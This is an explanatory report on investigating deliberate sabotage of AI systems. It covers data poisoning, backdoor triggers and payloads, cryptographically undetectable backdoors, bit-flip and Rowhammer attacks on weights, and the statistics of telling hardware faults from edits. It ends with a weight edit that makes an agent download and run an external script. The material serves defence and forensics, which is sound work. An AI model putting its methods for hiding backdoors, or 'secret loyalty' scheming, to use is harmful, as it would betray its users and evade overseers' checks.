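# Detecting and Attributing Deliberate Sabotage of AI Systems

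## What sabotage of an AI system is and what an investigator must establish

Sabotage of an AI system, in the broad sense, is a deliberate and concealed change that makes the system fail or serve the attacker while still appearing normal. The subject spans computer security, which has long experience with tampered software, and machine learning, whose models nobody writes line by line. Most kinds of tampering produce the same symptoms as some innocent fault or mistake, so an investigator must show more than that the system misbehaves.

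Suppose a company sells an AI model that writes code. The model works well for a payments firm for most of a year, but then the login code it writes for that firm starts accepting expired passwords. Other customers who make similar requests get sound code, and the company has not announced an update.

### What an attacker can change

The company built its model from training data, a very large collection of text and code. A training program used this data to adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A separate program, the serving code, loads the finished weights and uses them to answer customers' requests. Both programs run on hardware, which includes processors, memory and the firmware that controls them. An attacker can target any of these parts.

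Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In this case, the attacker might have posted flawed login routines on public code sites and waited for the company to collect them. Someone who can reach the finished weights can act more directly by making a targeted edit, which is a deliberate change to chosen weights or lines of code that produces a particular effect. An attacker could also replace the whole weights file with a model trained elsewhere. Alternatively, a few extra lines in the serving code could recognise the payments firm's account and insert a hidden instruction into its requests, leaving the weights unchanged. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) mentions random-number generators and third-party libraries among the code that an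 attacker might modify.

The company did not write those libraries itself. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victim through software, data or a model that the victim takes from others. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, extends the term to hardware and firmware. Hardware can also fail without an attacker. Silent data corruption, for example, is a hardware error that changes a result without raising an alarm.

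The fact that only one customer gets bad code suggests a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input or condition activates it. That input or condition is the trigger, and what the model does next is the payload. Here, the trigger might be a phrase in the payments firm's files, and the payload might be leaving out the password check. If the firm added that phrase last month, the fault would appear to be new even though the backdoor was already there.

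A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears in the model's input. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the model's later inputs. But an attacker who can predict the inputs may not need to control them. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine a coding model that reacts to naming styles found only in the code of US federal contractors. They also consider a passphrase that an agent inside the target organisation copies into its files, and a backdoor with two triggers, one of which would never appear in the developer's own tests. Because the trigger may be in the customer's files, an investigator should examine them as well as the developer's model.

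The best starting point for examining the model itself is a known-good copy, a version of the model or code that the investigator has reason to trust and can compare against. Subtracting its weights from the suspect model's weights gives the weight difference. An investigator without such a copy can attempt trigger reconstruction, a search for the input that activates a suspected backdoor. Any test of this kind will flag some models that nobody has tampered with, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags.

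### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne use the word "sabotage" more narrowly. They define model sabotage as making a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run. Model subversion, in their terms, plants malicious behaviour so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. The three forms of subversion they list are a steady political bias, a basic backdoor, and a "secret loyalty", in which the model would scheme for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They judge that current models lack the capabilities for a secret loyalty but may acquire them in the near future.

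They argue that degradation is easier to detect than a backdoor, because developers already measure what it damages. A company tracks its model's performance in use and runs it against benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A model that has become generally worse will score lower. A backdoor can go undetected in the same tests because they do not happen to contain its trigger.

They class political bias as subversion, yet consider it fairly easy to find, because an evaluator who keeps asking about sensitive topics will keep seeing it. This suggests drawing the line slightly differently, between changes that show all the time and changes that appear only under certain conditions. By the same reasoning, an attacker could degrade a model for only one customer, or by no more than the normal variation between versions, and benchmarks could well miss it. The claim that degradation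 is easy to catch holds best for damage that is both general and large.

In the coding case, the symptom is of little help in telling sabotage from subversion. The faulty login is subversion if the attacker plans to use it to enter the payments firm, and closer to sabotage if the aim is to make the product look shoddy. Knowing the technique does not settle the question either, because NIST lists data poisoning under both attacks on availability, which deny people timely and reliable use of a system, and attacks on integrity, which make it produce what the adversary wants.

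### Four questions

An investigator has four questions to answer, in this order. Has anything changed? Was the change deliberate? What was its purpose? Who made it?

Bad output alone does not show whether anything has changed. The model may have had the fault from the beginning, and the payments firm may only now have made a request that exposes it. Or text in the firm's files may be steering a sound model, an attack known as prompt injection. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes a procedure for investigating AI systems after an incident, describes a regulator who has no access to the model and studies a stand-in for it. The regulator can demonstrate systematic harmful behaviour, but cannot independently tell whether the cause lies inside the model or in its inputs.

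The company is better placed, since it can compare the running model with a trusted reference copy. A mismatch would show that something changed, but the comparison would miss a backdoor introduced through poisoned training data, because the reference copy would contain it too.

If the weights do differ, someone may have tampered with them, an engineer may have loaded the wrong version, or a memory fault may have corrupted the file. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists model drift, a decline in accuracy as the data a model receives moves away from its training data, alongside poisoning, backdoors and the substitution of one model for another. It lists these causes together so that investigators don't assume every incident has an adversary behind it. It treats even the evidence available with full access, such as a comparison of weights or a trace back to particular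 training examples, as an indicator and not as automatic proof of cause. Even a deliberate change may not be hostile, since an engineer could have altered the model for this one customer to make it faster and never noticed what happened to the password check.

Suppose the change was deliberate and unauthorised. The expired-password flaw may be the payload, a way into the payments firm, or it may be a side effect of an edit made for another purpose that nobody has yet noticed. Inspecting the altered part may not show the investigator which it is. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda that matches forensic questions to the evidence an AI system leaves behind, finds no forensic technique that can predict how a given influence on training will affect the resulting model. An investigator who has the poisoned examples therefore may not know everything the model learned from them. Methods for explaining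 a model's outputs exist, but nobody has evaluated them for forensic use. Most need valid input data, which an investigator may not have (with a backdoor, the trigger is what's missing). Their results also have an unknown margin of error, which makes them hard to defend in court.

Knowing the purpose of a modification suggests a beneficiary (the person, organisation or state whose interests it serves) but does not identify the culprit. Thieves would benefit from a hole in a payments firm's login, and a competitor or hostile government might too, even if somebody else planted it. The attacker may also have planted evidence to make the attack look like someone else's work (a false flag). Attribution is a judgement, held with stated confidence, about who carried out an attack. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for tracing a behaviour to its cause inside a model or its data, which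 an investigator can do without knowing who was responsible.

Work on the four questions may overlap. An intelligence service might name a suspect before anyone has found the change. But the company could not learn from the name which of its files to distrust, or whether the suspect had altered anything.

### Ordinary incident response and where it falls short

Organisations already have a routine for attacks on their computers. They detect the problem, contain it, preserve the evidence, find the cause, and recover. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current US government guidance, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note that most responses finished within a day or two when the previous edition appeared in 2012, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. They also warn that anomalies can have benign or malicious causes, so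 whoever detects one must analyse it before declaring an incident.

The stages can conflict. The payments firm wants the coding model fixed or switched off today, but the investigator would like to leave it running a little longer to see which requests trigger the fault and whether anyone tries to exploit it. Nelson and colleagues say each organisation must weigh this trade-off for itself. They also ask investigators to record what they do and to preserve the integrity and provenance of the data they collect.

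The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, adapts the routine to AI. Containment may mean going back to an earlier model, filtering requests or disabling the tools that a model can use. Any of these can destroy evidence, so responders should copy the weights and logs first. They should also keep the model's raw answers, because the same request may produce a different answer the next time. To find the cause, they examine the data, the model, the infrastructure and the policies around them. Attribution is a separate part of the analysis, with its own documentation. Recovery means restoring or retraining the model from a trusted baseline and testing it before customers use it again. The baseline must be trusted because rolling back to a version trained on the same poisoned data would reinstall the backdoor.

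In May 2026 NIST was still planning how to extend its incident-response guidance to AI, although Raunak and Cihon already listed resources from elsewhere, including an incident-response book from Japan's AI Safety Institute. They proposed two lines of work for NIST, one for attacks on AI systems and one for harm from the systems' misuse or malfunction. A responder at the coding company could not tell on the first morning which of the two the case belonged to, though the division is sensible in principle, because the answer depends on whether someone made the change on purpose. That is the investigator's second question.

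This routine works especially poorly for a poisoned model because responders usually begin with the logs. In a conventional break-in, the attacker does something to the victim's system, such as logging in or copying a file, and the system records it at about the time the harm occurs. In data poisoning, the attacker publishes the flawed examples on a site that the company does not run. The company's own authorised software collects them, and an approved training run uses them to update the model's weights. Months later, the payments firm sends an ordinary request, the serving code runs the approved weights normally, and the model returns insecure code. Nobody breaks in and no file changes when the harm occurs, so there is no unauthorised act to log at that point.

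Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a commentary for lawyers rather than research, also says that the compromise may precede the first odd behaviour by weeks or months. It adds that the resulting changes in output are hard to tell from normal drift. Banerjee and Aarne contrast poisoning with a change to program code, which security tools can flag.

Such an attack may still leave records. If the company logs requests and answers, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, the trigger and the payload may both be in the log, although nothing distinguishes them from millions of other entries. Records of where the training data came from may lead back to the flawed examples. A targeted edit or a swapped file requires someone to act on the company's own machines, and the access logs for that day may show it. However, the Coalition accepts that storage is finite and that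 organisations discard old data on a schedule. A company that keeps its logs for three months will have lost the relevant ones if the poisoning happened a year ago.

### Who counts as an outside attacker

An outside attacker is a person or group that the developing organisation never authorised to change the system, regardless of their location or which account they use. Such an attacker can poison public data without any access to the company. A supplier who hides malicious code in a library is also an outside attacker, even though the company chooses to install the library.

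Attackers who use stolen staff credentials are harder to classify, but they are outsiders because the company never granted them access. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity*, Chinese intelligence officers send deceptive emails to employees of an AI company and capture several engineers' credentials. They use this access to learn how the company filters its training data, then flood public code repositories with examples that will pass the filter. Everything they do inside the company happens under an employee's name, and most of it may be reading. An employee recruited by a foreign service is an insider, although Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the two categories overlap.

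The distinction affects how much an investigator can infer from where the change was made. Banerjee and Aarne observe that most of the data for the later stages of training comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes internal access. There are exceptions, they note, such as users who repeatedly give a thumbs-up to bad answers in the hope that the company will train on the ratings. Poison in a private dataset therefore narrows the list of suspects but doesn't limit it to staff. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor logins for unauthorised use of credentials, and a login from an unfamiliar machine while the employee was on holiday would be strong evidence that the credentials were stolen. Without such evidence, an investigator can tell from the log which account was used but still has to establish who was using it.

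## What mathematical proofs say about finding a planted change

When a test finds no backdoor, a better test might still find one. Cryptographers have tried to resolve this uncertainty with proofs that cover every possible test within stated limits, including tests nobody has invented yet. In the best-known result, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who trains a model for a client can plant a backdoor that the client has no practical way of finding.

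In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it has held back. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank's spot checks would almost certainly not include an application altered this way.

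### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor and also produces the key. Suppose an investigator receives a model from one of these procedures and runs a test that returns either "honest" or "altered". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test returns "altered" with practically the same probability for both procedures. A test that wrongly flags 2% of honest models would then also flag about 2% of backdoored ones, so a flag would not help the investigator tell them apart.

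The exact definitions of "efficient" and "practically the same" depend on a security parameter, *n*, which works much like the length of a key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The two probabilities are practically the same if the gap between them shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², or one over any other fixed power of *n*. An investigator with a faster computer gains little, because the attacker can choose a larger *n*.

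The definition also depends on what the investigator can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it from the model's inputs and outputs alone. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with access to all the weights. White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve.

### A signature as the trigger

The black-box construction uses a digital signature, which computers also use to check that a software update comes from its maker. A signature scheme has a secret key, which is used to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to produce one.

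Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input as having three parts: the ordinary contents, one bit encoding the answer the attacker wants, and a space for a signature. The altered model checks whether the signature is valid for the rest of the input. If it is, the model gives the answer encoded in the attacker's bit; otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the input and writes the signature into it, which changes at most *n* + 1 bits.

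The altered model behaves differently from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Anyone who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature, and the proof assumes that no efficient method can do that. Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail without them.

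The construction works for any model, but it is not white-box undetectable, because somebody who reads the network may notice the part that checks signatures. Even then, they could not produce a new triggering input, even after seeing many of the attacker's. An investigator could therefore know that a backdoor exists and still fail to reconstruct the trigger. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because the same paper gives a way to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the usual training updates leave its weights unchanged.

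Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built a version of the signature-based backdoor for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). They hide the message and signature in the least significant bits of chosen pixels, and a separate checking program overrides the classifier when the signature is valid. Anyone with the system's files could see that program. The paper also uses the same mechanism to mark a model as its owner's property and to admit only authorised users, so finding a signature checker does not by itself show hostile intent.

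### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. Its main case is random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer. The method sets that layer's parameters at random, applies a cosine to each unit's result, and trains only the final layer, which computes a weighted sum of the cosines. The sign of the sum determines the answer.

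The attacker follows this method on the correct data but draws random numbers that contain a faint repeating pattern along one secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can flip the sign of every cosine, and with it the model's answer, by adding the same small change to any input. Anyone else would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to tell the numbers from ordinary random draws. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, whose difficulty cryptographers already rely on for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

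The attacker triggers this backdoor by adding the same change to any input, so an observer who sees one triggering input can trigger the backdoor on any other. The signature version avoids this weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a further problem, which they credit to two other researchers: people without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that work better than the attacker's own. The backdoor may therefore be undetectable but give the key's owner no special power.

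It is also unclear how easily an attacker could build an undetectable backdoor. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether this requires specialised cryptographic tools or only ordinary numerical software, and finds some parts harder to implement than the theory suggests.

### How far the results reach

The attacker in these proofs controls the training, or at least its random numbers. This describes a dishonest contractor better than a stranger who posts flawed code on public sites. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would fail their white-box standard, because existing statistical methods can detect its traces.

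*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof needs a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, so the investigator knows what an honest model looks like. The weights of a large pre-trained model follow no known distribution, so the proof does not carry over to these models. This is not evidence that their backdoors are easy to find.

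The investigator in the proofs also has less to work with than a real one might. The signature proof holds even if the investigator can query both the original and the altered model, so comparing their answers would not help, but comparing the two files would reveal the added checker at once. With random Fourier features, the attacker builds the change into the model from the start, so there is no earlier version to compare. The investigator cannot detect the change even with access to the training data and the random numbers, but lacks a trustworthy record of how those numbers were generated.

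Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together, while the trainer proves that it ran the agreed program. They warn that producing this proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The approach suits a client who is only renting computers, because a client who relies on the trainer's expertise has no agreed program to check against.

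Logs of old requests would also help an investigator who had found the signature checker inside the altered model. The checker contains the public key, so the investigator could run it on every logged request and pick out the ones with valid signatures. This would show when somebody had used the backdoor, but it would not let the investigator create a new trigger.

### Extending the proofs to deeper networks and language models

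*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to general neural networks and, with techniques for hiding messages in text, to language models. Its proof depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The honest developer must scramble the model too, because the guarantee applies only when both programs are scrambled. Bogdanov and colleagues object that such scrambling is still far from practical and makes the honest models contrived.

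Their own construction needs no scrambling and covers deep networks. It is also stronger in one respect: the honest and altered models are so close statistically that even a test with unlimited computing power gains only a small advantage in telling them apart. The theorem requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. Language models normally learn their first layer, so the theorem does not cover them. The attack is also limited, because the key only lets the attacker change an input considerably while hardly changing the output. An attacker could use that to slip a harmful item past a filter, but not to make a coding model write a flawed login.

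The most relevant recent result for language models, from Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), favours the investigator. The paper considers an attacker who can only poison the training data, by choosing which inputs receive the malicious answer. The model has to learn the rule for the trigger from those examples. If ordinary training can extract the rule, an investigator with as many labelled examples can extract it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. A secret key doesn't change this, because it affects the model only through those examples.

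Kaneko tested this with two secret rules on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. The first rule depended on a single position in the sequence. After training on 10,000 triggering sequences, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models trained by the defender did almost as well, at 85% to 93%. The second rule combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers. Both sets of models scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

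In that experiment, half of all possible inputs were triggers, whereas a real attacker would want a trigger that almost never appears by accident. The theorem also assumes the investigator has thousands of triggering examples, and the coding company in the payments case might have a handful. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining these examples is a separate problem. In another experiment, he got the labels by running an existing trigger-reconstruction tool on the backdoored model. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, took more computation as the number rose, and mostly failed when ten strings had to appear together.

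The result does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Attackers can therefore use a targeted edit to hide a trigger in a way that they cannot with poisoned answers.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An investigator who has both the model and a suspicious request has an easier task than one who has only the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study the easier task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks a function to represent the honest model, then receives a random trigger and produces an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share of inputs. The defender receives either the original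 function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can almost always tell whether an input is a trigger, meaning one on which the planted change alters the model's answer, provided the share of such inputs is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender repeatedly learns a replacement from small samples of the suspect model's own answers, then takes a vote among the replacements on the suspicious input. Most of the samples contain no triggers, so a disagreement between the vote and the suspect model suggests that the input is a trigger.

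With realistic computing power, the defence still works for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It fails for general computer circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Some classes allow checks that need much less computation. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and if all inputs are equally likely, the defender can flag those that need unusually many questions.

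Christiano and colleagues assume a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger would easily make detection impossible. This is the weak point of their guarantee, since real attackers do choose, as in Banerjee and Aarne's example of a model that reacts to the naming styles of federal contractors. The VC condition is also demanding, because a network with billions of weights is so flexible that the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change a tiny share of its answers. Information about how the attacker built the model could help even where the proof rules out defence. In Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated example, anyone who had the original key could easily spot the trigger.

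### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) ask in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* whether a defender could remove a planted change without first detecting it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Their method is based on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on some inputs, and a user doesn't trust its answer for *x* + *y*. The user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never asks for *x* + *y* directly, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting that answer.

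The trick works only when the right answers have a structure that lets the defender rebuild one answer from several others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. They also give a method for cleaning a whole model when the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few parts of the input. These conditions apply to the real-world task, and the attacker may alter the model in any way that leaves it accurate on average. Nobody has shown that writing secure login code has such a structure, and the paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work on real systems.

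Another repair, proposed in the 2022 paper, adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. It works only if the attacker's changes to an input stay within a limit, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan to exceed it. Even a perfect repair would not answer the investigator's questions, because the cleaned model behaves essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

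### What an investigator can use

For the kinds of model that the theorems cover, no amount of testing can certify that a model from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors. Investigators should therefore put more effort into evidence from outside the model, such as training records, the source of the random numbers and stored requests. A working trigger recovered by a practical scanner still shows that a backdoor exists, even though the scanner might miss others.

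A proof that an attack is possible doesn't show how often anyone carries it out. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness. A saboteur may have little reason to attempt one if a simpler backdoor would pass the tests the victim runs.

The secret key could, however, help with attribution. Bogdanov and colleagues note that their backdoor could serve as proof of who trained a model, since nobody else could efficiently produce a key that works. Similarly, with the signature construction, investigators who seized a key from a suspect's computer could use it to sign a new input and see whether that input triggered the backdoor. If it did, this would tie the key to the backdoor, but investigators would still have to rule out that the suspect had stolen the key or that somebody else had put it on the computer.

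## Telling random corruption from a deliberate edit

An attacker who managed one of the white-box constructions would leave nothing in the weights that a test could find. In other cases, investigators can see a difference and have to decide whether someone made it on purpose. Suppose the coding company compares the model that served the payments firm with its archived copy and finds that some weights do not match. A failing memory chip, a routine conversion, a bug in the program that loads the weights, or an attacker could have changed them.

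### What each cause leaves behind

Hardware errors leave different traces depending on when they happen. If a memory cell loses its value after training, only one bit of one weight is wrong. Further errors often come from the same chip or the same row of cells, so they lie close together in memory. If a processor miscalculates during training, however, the error enters an update to the weights, and every later update builds on it. By the end of training, almost any weight may differ slightly from what it would have been without the error.

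Ordinary engineering changes far more weights, but often by amounts an investigator can bound. Companies often convert a model from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, which changes each weight by at most about 0.4%. Compression to 8-bit integers, a form of quantization, is coarser. A common scheme divides the range from zero to a layer's largest weight into 127 steps and rounds every weight to the nearest step. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) reports that this lowered the accuracy of four image classifiers by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Pruning, another kind of compression, sets many weights to exactly zero.

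Further training, or fine-tuning, usually changes a large share of the weights slightly. Some fine-tuning methods confine the change to a simple "low-rank" pattern, which an investigator with a known-good copy can try to interpret. The company can check a conversion by repeating it. If an engineer runs the same conversion on the archived model and gets a different file, the conversion alone doesn't explain the changes.

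A software bug leaves a pattern that follows the program's logic. A loading program might read one block of the file twice, swap two matrices or fill the end of a layer with zeros. The changes can be large and neat enough to look deliberate. But a bug will usually do the same thing to another model, or to the same model on another machine. An attacker who altered the loading program could produce that repetition too, so somebody still has to read the code.

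A targeted edit typically makes large changes to a few weights. The attacker picks those weights for their role in the model, and the effect is specific.

| Cause | Number of changes | Size | Position | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error after training | Few | One bit each, so tiny or enormous | Same chip or memory row | None, or general collapse |
| Processor error during training | Potentially most weights | Mostly small | Throughout the model | Slight drift, sometimes unstable training |
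| Conversion, compression or further training | A large share of the weights | Small, except for pruned weights | Throughout the layers that engineers processed | Small change in accuracy, or the new skill they intended |
| Software bug | Anything from one block to the whole model | Often large | Regular, following the program's logic | Usually general, sometimes limited to certain inputs |
| Targeted edit | Usually few | Often large | Follows the model's internal structure | Specific, often conditional |

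An attacker can avoid the pattern in the last row of the table. Fine-tuning the model after editing it would hide a few large changes among millions of small ones, and fine-tuning it on poisoned examples would look like any other fine-tuning.

### One wrong bit in a 16-bit number

Bfloat16 uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. For ordinary numbers, the value is

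± 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128).

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and its fraction is zero. If the top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 254 and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the lowest fraction bit flips instead, the number becomes 0.5 × (1 + 1/128), about 0.504. Most other flips also have mild effects. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the number to 1, and flipping the second-highest shrinks it to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which effectively deletes one weight from the model.

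Random corruption of a bfloat16 model tends to be either barely noticeable or catastrophic, so a model that still works well but has acquired one precise fault fits the pattern badly. In bfloat16, any number smaller than 2 has a zero in its top exponent bit, and nearly all of a language model's weights are that small. Flipping that bit to one usually multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, and one weight that large can swamp everything the model computes from it. If a fault is equally likely to hit any of the 16 bits, a single flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. With ten independent flips, the chance that at least one hits it is about 48%.

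Weights stored as eight-bit integers are much safer from bit flips. Even flipping the top bit moves the weight by only 128 steps, roughly the size of the layer's largest weight. An investigator has to know the number format before judging whether the damage is out of proportion to the number of changes.

### Experiments with random and chosen flips

Rakin and colleagues compared random and chosen bit flips in simulation. To choose each flip, they ranked the bits in each layer by how steeply the model's error would rise, tried the best candidates, and kept the most harmful one in the whole network. They repeated this until the model failed. Their main target was ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. Thirteen chosen flips among its 93 million bits cut accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Only 11 were needed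 to make the larger ResNet-50 fail. Flipping 100 random bits in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

In a floating-point version of ResNet-18, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to make the network useless. The collapse of a floating-point model after one flip is therefore no evidence that someone chose the bit, but if an 8-bit model collapses after 13 flips, it is reasonable to suspect that someone chose them.

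In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. They used Rowhammer, which accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that cells in nearby rows change value. The attack requires the attacker to share the GPU with the victim and error correction to be off. On an NVIDIA A6000, they caused eight flips and tried four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit and cut average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. The other two hit fraction bits and changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02 percentage points.

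The researchers could not choose which weight to hit, so they repeatedly shifted the victim's data by a random distance and reported the worst result from 50 attempts. For the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the accuracy on average. They saw no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, and found that error correction would stop the attack but make AI models run 3% to 10% slower.

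This kind of sabotage is hard to distinguish from an accident. The attacker causes the flips deliberately, but each one is a real hardware fault, at a physically weak spot in the memory and in a weight that nobody selected, so neither its size nor its position reveals intent. The file on disk still matches the archive because only the copy in the GPU's memory is wrong. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as records of who else was using the GPU and what their programs were doing.

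OneFlip, another 2025 attack, plants a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping a single bit, rather than just breaking the model. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, describes how they chose the bit and designed a matching trigger pattern. Images with the trigger received the attacker's label 99.6% of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of only 0.06%. One bit is the smallest possible memory fault, so an investigator who only counted changed bits would have no reason to suspect an attack.

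### How often hardware corrupts a model by accident

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six (1.4%) to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models estimated one such event every week or two. Meta attributed another 54 interruptions to software bugs, but a bug can stop a training run without altering any weights.

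These rates come from very large clusters. Meta's figure is roughly one event per 400 years of running time on a single GPU, so a company serving a model from eight GPUs might expect one about every 50 years. This estimate is rough at best, because it covers only the corruption that Meta noticed and traced. It leaves out unnoticed errors, which an investigator would most like to count.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of silent data corruption. Most of the errors in individual calculations were fairly small, but the weights still drifted away from those produced on the healthy machines, and some runs showed sudden jumps in the training loss. After a fault of this kind, an investigator would find differences spread through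 the model, much like those from a little extra training. A handful of large changes in an otherwise identical file would need another explanation.

### The clustering test

The position of the changes can suggest that an edit was deliberate. Suppose a model has 32 equal layers and ten of its weights have changed, all in the same layer. If errors fell evenly and independently across the layers, each of the nine after the first would have a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same layer as the first. The probability that all ten share a layer would then be 32⁻⁹, about 3 in 10¹⁴. This seems to rule out an accident, but only if accidental errors would be even and independent.

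The arithmetic is correct, but real errors do not fall evenly across the weights. A row in the type of memory that Lin and colleagues attacked holds one or two kilobytes, enough for 500 to 1,000 weights in a 16-bit format. One of the 32 layers in a model with eight billion weights takes up about 500 megabytes. If a single bad row causes ten errors, they will therefore almost certainly all be in one layer.

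The useful comparison is between how often faults and edits each produce this pattern. As an invented example, suppose repair records show that when this type of machine corrupts several weights at once, they all fall in one layer in 20% of incidents, and that 90% of targeted edits would stay within one layer. The clustering then multiplies the odds of an edit by 4.5. If faults that corrupt weights were 100 times as common as edits to begin with, a fault would still be the more likely explanation, by about 22 to 1. An investigator who assumed that faults spread evenly across layers would have been practically certain of an attack.

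Scattered changes do not rule out an attack either. Rakin and colleagues observed that the most damaging bit flips in ResNet models tended to be spread evenly across the layers. In VGG16, another image classifier, nine of the 15 flips the attack needed were in the first six layers.

Comparing the changes with the memory layout and the model's structure helps more. In a typical language model, the weights of a feed-forward neuron fill a row in each of two matrices and a column in a third. Files usually store a matrix row by row, so the entries of a column are a full row apart. In a model with 12,000 neurons per layer, that means one weight in every 12,000. A failing memory row damages addresses that are close together, so it would hardly ever change only the weights in one column. Changes that fill one neuron's rows and column, and affect nothing else, therefore suggest that software caused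 them, but the investigator still has to determine whether it was a bug or a deliberate edit.

### The footprint of the Lazarus edit

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published an edit with this structure, which they call Lazarus (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*). It targets AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, demonstrated it on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an eight-billion-weight model. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes how he changed ten neurons and then set the agent to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent issued a command to download and run an external script.

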